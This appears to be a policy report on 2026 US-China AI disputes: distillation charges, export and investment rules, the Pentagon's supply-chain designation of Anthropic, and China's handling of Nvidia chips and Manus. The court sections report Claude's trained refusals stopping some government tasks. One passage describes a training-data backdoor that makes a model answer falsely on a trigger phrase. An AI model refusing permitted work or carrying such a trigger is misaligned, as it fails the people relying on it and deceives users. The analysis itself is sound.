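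The three companies had not replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but accepted that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That could explain some resemblance between the models, but it would not explain fraudulent accounts.

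In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further than either company in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name), described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory says DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the outputs of a dozen American models, but at least eight of those models came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used these models only for later versions, which the advisory does not mention. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download under a permissive licence. These errors do not show that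 the accusations are false, but they are a reason to ask for the evidence behind the stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson defended the companies, saying the allegations were groundless and that distillation was a neutral technique American companies also use. The spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted on the allegations. Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment.

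### Why export law hardly reaches outputs

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. Ordinary answers about Python or tax law are not on the control list, and the headquarters test applies only to chips. If an answer contained controlled technical data, the data would need a licence regardless of who wrote it. BIS could also control access to a particular model by letter, but when it did this to Anthropic, it cut off all the company's customers along with the distillers.

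Distillers are under suspicion for conduct that no export rule forbids, and other laws give the American companies little remedy. Distillers break a contract when they violate the terms of use, and opening accounts under false names may be fraud. A copyright claim would be weak because US law protects only works with a human author. A trade-secret claim would be stronger if the distiller had extracted reasoning that the model normally hides. In every case, the American company would still have to enforce a judgment against a defendant in Hangzhou or Beijing.

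The US government has mostly responded with warnings. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused foreign actors of copying American models and removing their safeguards (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). TechRadar describes a State Department cable that asked diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that BIS had not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

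A listing would do little to stop distillation. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for other reasons, and Anthropic still attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company in the summer of 2026. A listing could punish a distiller by making chips and other supplies harder to get, but the distiller's access to Claude depends on Anthropic.

The companies' own defences may therefore matter more. The security agencies advised American developers to share information about suspicious accounts and to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a competitor's training data, but a customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would also get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic, the only source for these results, reported in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to collect and could block legitimate requests in fewer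 than 0.1 per cent of cases.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic had never sold Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026), but a Chinese company could still sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing any customer more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another country it does not serve. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever they operated. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

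The ban closely resembles BIS's headquarters test for chips, but the law did not require it. An American developer could lawfully have sold the same service to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. BIS did not restrict that subsidiary's access to rented chips until 14 months later. BIS has restricted access to Claude only for 18 days in June 2026, when every foreign user needed a licence for two of the models.

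A private ban is quicker to apply than a government one but gives the customer less protection. Anthropic does not have to publish evidence or show that a customer did anything wrong, and a Singaporean company with a 60 per cent Chinese owner cannot apply for a licence that would exempt it. The company can still buy from another developer, whereas an Entity List entry binds every supplier of the items it covers. The ownership threshold does not cover a start-up that moves from Beijing to Singapore and belongs to its Chinese founders personally, because it has no Chinese parent company. Anthropic would have to decide whether someone in China controls it in practice.

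Distillation shows how hard the ban is to enforce. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges all came after the ban. Resellers run large networks of accounts and mix the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and says that a new account replaces each one it closes.

### American money in Chinese AI companies

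The US government also restricts investment in Chinese AI developers, because experienced investors give start-ups more than money: they recruit staff, make introductions and share advice drawn from the other companies they back. The Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers American investments in companies that develop certain technologies and are located in, or controlled from, China, Hong Kong or Macau. Congress wrote the programme into law at the end of 2025.

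For AI the rule relies on the amount of computation used in training, together with the system's purpose:

| AI system the company develops | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | Not invest |
| More than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Not invest |
| Exclusively for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use, with any amount of computation | Not invest |
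| More than 10²³ operations, but below the limits above | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |

DeepSeek's V3, which upset the American stock market, took a reported 2.788 million chip-hours to train. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which would not have triggered the investment ban on computation alone. An American fund buying a private stake in a company whose largest model was that size would have had to notify the Treasury, but could have gone ahead.

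The thresholds also miss companies that build products on other developers' models and train little themselves. The American backers of the start-up Manus could argue that it is such a company. The rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so an American can generally buy Zhipu's stock in Hong Kong. That exception follows from the rule's purpose, since a small shareholder brings no contacts or advice, although the company still benefits if demand raises its share price.

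This rule puts the legal duty on the American investor, who must investigate the Chinese developer and can be fined for getting it wrong. Although the developer is the one under suspicion, it has nothing to file and no hearing to contest the Treasury's view.

### Foreign buyers of American AI companies

For foreign investment in the United States, CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign buyer control of an American company. Since the 2018 reforms, it can also review some non-controlling stakes in companies that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Its authority over these stakes depends more on the access and rights the investor gets than on the size of the stake.

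Suppose a foreign fund buys 3 per cent of an American developer of critical technology. CFIUS usually cannot review the deal if the fund gets only shares. It can if the fund also gets a board seat, the right to attend board meetings as an observer, access to private technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. This is why a Gulf investor may prefer passive shares, and why non-voting stock resolved the concerns over G42's investment in the chip designer Cerebras.

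A full CFIUS review can take 45 days, followed by an investigation of another 45 and up to 15 for the President to decide. Notifying CFIUS is usually voluntary but is mandatory for some deals, including many in which the investor would need an export licence to receive the company's technology. Export controls therefore affect which investments the government hears about. While entry 4E091 was on the control list, the weights of a large closed model probably counted as critical technology. Since BIS removed the entry, a developer whose only sensitive asset is its weights has a weaker obligation to report a foreign minority investor, even though the investor could learn just as much from a seat on the board.

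CFIUS treats the buyer as a possible threat and the American company as something to protect, but the company also faces consequences. The company signs the notification, can be fined for failing to make a required filing, and may lose its investor. If it closes a deal without notifying CFIUS, officials can review the deal years later, and the President can order the buyer to give up the company.

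## The Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work under two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. Most of the companies that US officials have treated as security risks had a tie to China or sold to someone who did, but Anthropic is an American company that turns away Chinese-controlled customers. The dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use an AI model. Two weeks after the exclusion, a Pentagon official argued that Anthropic's foreign employees, including Chinese nationals, added to the risk, but that argument seems to have played little part in the decision.

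### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick a target and launch a strike itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, its AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds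 of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. For instance, an agency can often lawfully buy people's location records, and a model could combine them with other data to profile millions of people.

The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits, and that a supplier should not add its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The worry is reasonable, because a commander who relies on a system needs to know that it will work in any lawful operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, and he supported the government in court.

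### From ultimatum to designation

In mid-February a senior Pentagon official said that disentangling Claude from military systems would be painful and that "we are going to make sure they pay a price", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that the military cannot do without it.

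Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic.

Afterwards, on 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum explaining the risk. Hegseth signed the designations the next day, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here".

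Hegseth's post would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The formal designations were narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department later took much the same position on one of the two designations. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, it told the California court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a Pentagon system under a general licence. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

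### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth used two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code and section 4713 of title 41. Both require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They differ in several other ways:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
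| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Government information technology more broadly |
| Supplier's right to respond | None in the statute itself | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
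| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

The laws' definitions of supply-chain risk matter most. A supplier that secretly programmed a targeting system to fail over a certain country would pose a risk under either law. A supplier that openly sells a model trained to refuse certain orders falls under section 3252 only if it counts as an adversary. Section 4713 has no such requirement, and a judge could decide that the refusals "manipulate" how the product works. Another judge could decide that the word should cover only hostile acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously".

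Because of the rule on where to sue, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, finding that they did not appear to be aimed at the government's stated security interests (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). On 27 August she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the section 3252 designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

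Lin began with Michael's memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that this was impossible, because a model on a Pentagon system is a fixed file that the company cannot access, alter or switch off. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

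Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do that. The only thing that set Anthropic apart was the Pentagon's distrust, which officials had tied to the company's public statements. Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained in his post of the company's "arrogance". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

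The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two restrictions had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. The timing alone is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Anthropic's refusal and the publicity came in the same few weeks. The officials' statements are better evidence of why they acted.

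Lin also found that the designation broke the law it was based on. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts, which would not include a company openly stating its terms. Hegseth had not explained why a milder step, such as ending the contract, would not have been enough. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time. She also found that Anthropic, as a domestic company, had a constitutional right to respond before the government acted.

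Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. In the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation.

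At the hearing in May, the judges pressed both sides on the "black box" nature of the technology, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. The phrase means that nobody can reliably tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas put most weight on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Unlike a contract term, which only tells the customer what it may not do, a trained refusal stays in the model and works without further action by the company. Katsas noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed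 the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. He concluded that the Pentagon had ample reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic can prove that it has no way to access an installed model, but that would not prove that the model will follow every lawful order. The two incidents, as Lin describes them, are less convincing. In the one refusal she describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about the operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon can also test a model for unwanted refusals before installing it, as it would test any other product for defects.

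On the constitutional claims, Katsas found that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and then gave it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. He saw no retaliation because, in his view, the Pentagon excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. If he is right about the motive, the free-speech claim fails, since a buyer may refuse to deal with a supplier that rejects its terms.

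Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had been on the panel that refused in April to suspend the designation. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

Outside critics have focused on the definition of supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk and that contractors cannot be sure where the limit lies. For example, many software licences forbid certain uses, and some programs stop working when a customer breaks the terms. A broad reading of section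 4713 might cover the makers of such software too.

The two rulings are partly compatible. They interpret different laws, and the government conceded to Lin that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. A judge could accept that the Pentagon may exclude a model that might refuse orders and still regard that wider ban as punishment. But the courts gave conflicting accounts of the motive, even though Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute. What officials wrote at the time better supports Lin's account. In support of Katsas's account, Hegseth demanded a contract term in his ultimatum and did not ask Anthropic to stop talking.

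### What is still in force

The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under section 4713, although the section 3252 designation is void. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had accepted notice after the event, which section 4713 allows when the national security need is urgent.

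Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so the three cases are encouraging for Anthropic but a weak basis for a forecast. The court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

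The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) lists it as still open in October.

### The argument about foreign staff

In a declaration to the California court on 17 March, eight days after Anthropic sued, Michael argued that the company employed many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, and that this increased the risk. He said that other AI laboratories raised the same concern but that their conduct offset it. The usual worry is that Chinese law can require citizens, as well as companies, to help the country's intelligence services.

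The argument does not appear in Lin's detailed account of the original memorandum. There, Michael gave four reasons why the risk had grown:

- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It had supposedly asked for a role in approving operations.
- It used the negotiations for publicity.
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

None of these reasons concerns the nationality of Anthropic's staff. Judges normally assess an official decision on the reasons given at the time, so a reason that first appears in a lawsuit carries less weight. The government tried to avoid this problem by adding Michael's declarations to the official record as a fuller explanation of his thinking.

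The claim about foreign staff in Michael's 17 March declaration did little to help the Pentagon. Lin cited the declaration several times but did not discuss that claim. She did point out that the declaration's central warning, that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, was missing from Michael's next declaration a week later. In his summary of why the Pentagon's decision was justified, Katsas cited Claude's built-in restrictions and the dispute over the overseas operation, but not foreign staff.

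The argument could refer to two dangers. One is theft, since an employee might copy Claude's weights or explain Anthropic's methods to someone in Beijing. This is the usual concern about technology transfer, and the one behind the deemed-export rule. But theft would not change how the Pentagon's copy of Claude works, so it is not a supply-chain risk under either law.

The other danger is tampering by an employee working for Chinese intelligence, who could slip examples into the training data that make Claude give false answers only when it sees a particular phrase. That would fit both definitions, and Chinese intelligence, unlike Amodei, is an "adversary". Lin relied on the Pentagon's testing, which the government had not challenged with evidence, but testing could easily miss this kind of tampering because testers may never try the right phrase.

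The Pentagon could have built a serious case on this. It would have needed to show who at Anthropic can change the training data, how the company vets those people and who checks their work, and then to compare Anthropic with its competitors. The conduct of other laboratories' leaders is a poor substitute for that comparison, because a chief executive's willingness to sign a contract is very weak evidence of whether one of the company's engineers is a spy.

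Hegseth's ultimatum is the clearest sign that foreign staff were not the deciding factor in the designation. He offered to leave Anthropic undesignated if it accepted the "all lawful uses" clause by 27 February, which would not have changed who worked there. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic its clearance while the company employed foreign researchers. Reviews for such clearances normally cover foreign ownership and influence, although the people who handle classified material must themselves be US citizens.

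### Chip controls and foreign investors

It is unclear whether Anthropic's support for tighter limits on chip sales to China than the Trump administration adopted contributed to its treatment. That position does not appear in the reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memorandum or in Katsas's summary. The Pentagon's file does contain a long essay from January 2026 in which Amodei argued against selling chips to China, among many other things, but Lin cites only its passages on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

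Anthropic's position on China was public. Its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*), two days before Amodei and Michael began exchanging emails. Officials may have disliked the company's lobbying on chips, and Trump's description of Anthropic as "radical left" suggests that some of the hostility went beyond the contract. But there is no direct evidence that chip policy was a reason for the designation.

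The same is true of Anthropic's foreign investors, who include state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) names units of Google and Amazon as the only publicly held companies that own 10 per cent or more of its stock. The court rule requiring that disclosure does not cover state funds, however large their stakes. The Pentagon also had a preliminary due-diligence report on Anthropic from an outside vendor, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Such reports often examine a company's owners, but Lin found that this one gave no evidence of the risks the Pentagon had cited.

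## How China treats foreign chipmakers and departing AI start-ups

Chinese officials treat Nvidia as a security risk because they suspect that Washington could use the company's chips to track or disable Chinese computers, and because they do not want Chinese AI companies to depend on a supplier that the US government can cut off. They also try to prevent promising AI start-ups from leaving China. In 2026 they made Meta give up Manus, a start-up it had already bought.

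### Published rules and unpublished guidance

China's commerce and science ministries keep a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a paper by a Chinese disputes lawyer, points out that the catalogue's controls on speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interfaces cover only technology designed for Chinese and China's minority languages. A company that sells an English-language product can therefore argue that it needs no licence. The ministries can also add entries as needed. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, they added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in whether TikTok's algorithm could be sold with the app.

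Security review of foreign investment is much broader. Since January 2021, an office in the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, has reviewed direct and indirect foreign investments that may affect national security. Investors must notify the office before they gain "actual control" of a business in fields such as key technologies and important information technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that an investor with less than half the shares can have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A full review has three stages and takes up to 105 working days, or about five months, but officials can extend the last stage. They can approve a deal, attach conditions, prohibit it or order the parties to undo it, and the companies cannot appeal.

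The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, can summon a company to explain a suspected flaw in a product. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. A formal cybersecurity review can have harsher results. After one in May 2023, the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron.

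Officials also tell companies privately which chips to buy and whose money to accept. Companies have no published order to challenge, and most of the evidence for this guidance comes from unnamed sources in press reports.

### The alleged back door in the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. A back door is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its owner's controls. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not name the experts or publish any test of an H20.

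Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

In May 2025 US Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location verification in exported AI chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. On 23 July, eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification.

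A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is without being able to read the chip's data or switch it off. The server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Remote shutdown would need another mechanism, such as a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new digital permit.

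The regulator had reason to worry about future chips, but its claim about the H20 was unproven, because a bill in Congress is not evidence of what is inside a chip already on sale. However, Chinese buyers cannot fully inspect Nvidia's circuits, and they depend on its software updates, which a future US law could require to include tracking. Tracking that would help US investigators find a smuggled chip would also show them where Chinese companies keep their computers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is therefore unlikely to reassure Beijing.

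The timing suggests that security was not the only motive. The regulator acted about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, when the chip could again compete with Chinese ones.

### From discouraging purchases to rationing them

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, especially for government work, and had asked some why they did not use Chinese chips. A month earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that the remark had offended senior Chinese officials and contributed to the guidance. In September, according to the same newspaper, the cyberspace regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for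 China.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The ban reportedly covered all foreign AI chips, so the alleged back door in the H20 cannot have been the only reason for it.

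The H200 was harder to refuse because it was much more powerful. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the chip in. Later that month Reuters reported that officials had conditionally approved the first purchases, but the chips did not arrive for months. In July, the Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy limited numbers. Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

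By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That was about a tenth of what each could reportedly buy under its US licence. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong, where most of the licensed chips must stay, lacks the electricity to run them. If each company kept 90,000 there, their servers would together need about 230 megawatts, excluding cooling.

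China's rationing of the H200 fits a fear of dependence better than a certainty that Washington could switch the chip off. If officials were sure of that, they would probably not let the country's leading developers train models on it. A small supply eases the shortage while leaving Chinese chipmakers most of their customers. It also limits the damage if deliveries stop, as they had by mid-November 2026.

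### How a Singapore company came under Chinese review

Manus is an AI agent, a program that breaks a task into steps and uses language models to carry them out. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the early version, which launched in March 2025. That spring the American venture fund Benchmark led a $75 million investment. In the summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. Asia Times reports that Manus cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40, relocated those who remained, and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta, in a deal reportedly worth $2 billion or more.

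Ten days later the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with China's rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

The NDRC's review office prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence decision did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports that officials had never before used the 2021 measures to unwind a completed deal.

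O'Melveny also explains why the other laws were less useful. Export-control and data rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership. Merger law would have required the regulator to have evidence of harm to competition and to publish its reasoning. A security review was quicker and required almost no explanation.

The review faced a legal difficulty because the measures cover investment in China, and Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Chambers suggests that officials may have treated Manus's development in Beijing, its move to Singapore and its sale to Meta as a single process. Chinese law covers "indirect" investment, and the decision refers to the Manus "project" without naming a company.

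Experts quoted in state media made a similar case. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises a commentary in which a lawyer argued that Manus was an important information technology, that Meta would gain actual control, and that the companies had not notified the authorities as they should have. She warned of foreign control of Manus's algorithms, the loss of its engineers and the exposure of Chinese data. Zhu Youping, a researcher at an NDRC information centre, told Asia Times that the origin of the technology, data and staff mattered, not the place of registration.

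Another lawyer, quoted by China's state broadcaster, said that Manus had moved its core business abroad and left only minor operations in its Chinese company. He unintentionally supported Meta's best counterargument, which is that it bought very little that was still in China. Moving the technology out might have broken the export rules, but officials never announced that it had. The decision is easier to defend as policy than as a reading of the law. If a start-up could avoid review by moving to Singapore a few months before a sale, many others with an American buyer would do the same.

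### Undoing the sale

By June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August Manus said it would become independent again and delete some of the user data created since the sale. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) cites a person close to Manus who said Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other former shareholders had bought the company back for $2 billion. Meta therefore seems to have recovered most or all of its money. It also had more than five months to learn from Manus's code and staff, which deleting user data cannot undo.

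The reversal of its sale to Meta left Manus more Chinese than before. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By October its parent was Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, according to *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026). AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the parent had just raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and existing investors including Tencent. Benchmark is not among the investors named.

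China had no direct authority over Meta's shares in a Singapore company, but it had influence over most of the parties involved. Tencent does most of its business in China, and Chinese advertisers provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. The founders were in Beijing while officials considered the case.

### Travel and American money

Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two of Manus's founders, met NDRC officials in Beijing in March 2026. Asia Times reported that they were then barred from leaving the country, but the Wall Street Journal, as Chambers summarises it, reported that officials had advised them to stay without imposing a formal exit ban. Founders under investigation would find such advice hard to ignore. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

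The Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. RSIS's *Global China, China Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* reports that Beijing warned AI founders against "talent transfer" in March 2026, and that another start-up, MicoMind, then distanced itself from American businesses. None of these reports describes a published rule. The Chinese guidance limits where engineers may go, unlike the American deemed-export rule, which covers what a foreign employee may see at work.

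Chinese officials have also discouraged American investment. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported in April that agencies including the NDRC had told several companies, among them Moonshot AI, to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. Reuters, relaying the same report, added that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance and did not want it to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission. US rules already prohibit some such investments, so both governments may now forbid the same deal. Chinese start-ups have to ask officials what they will allow, while the US thresholds are public.

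### Headquarters and origin

The American and Chinese tests address different fears:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an AI company Chinese | Its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in China | Its technology, staff and data came from China |
| Main fear about Nvidia's chips | A rival will gain computing power | Chinese companies will depend on a supplier that Washington controls |
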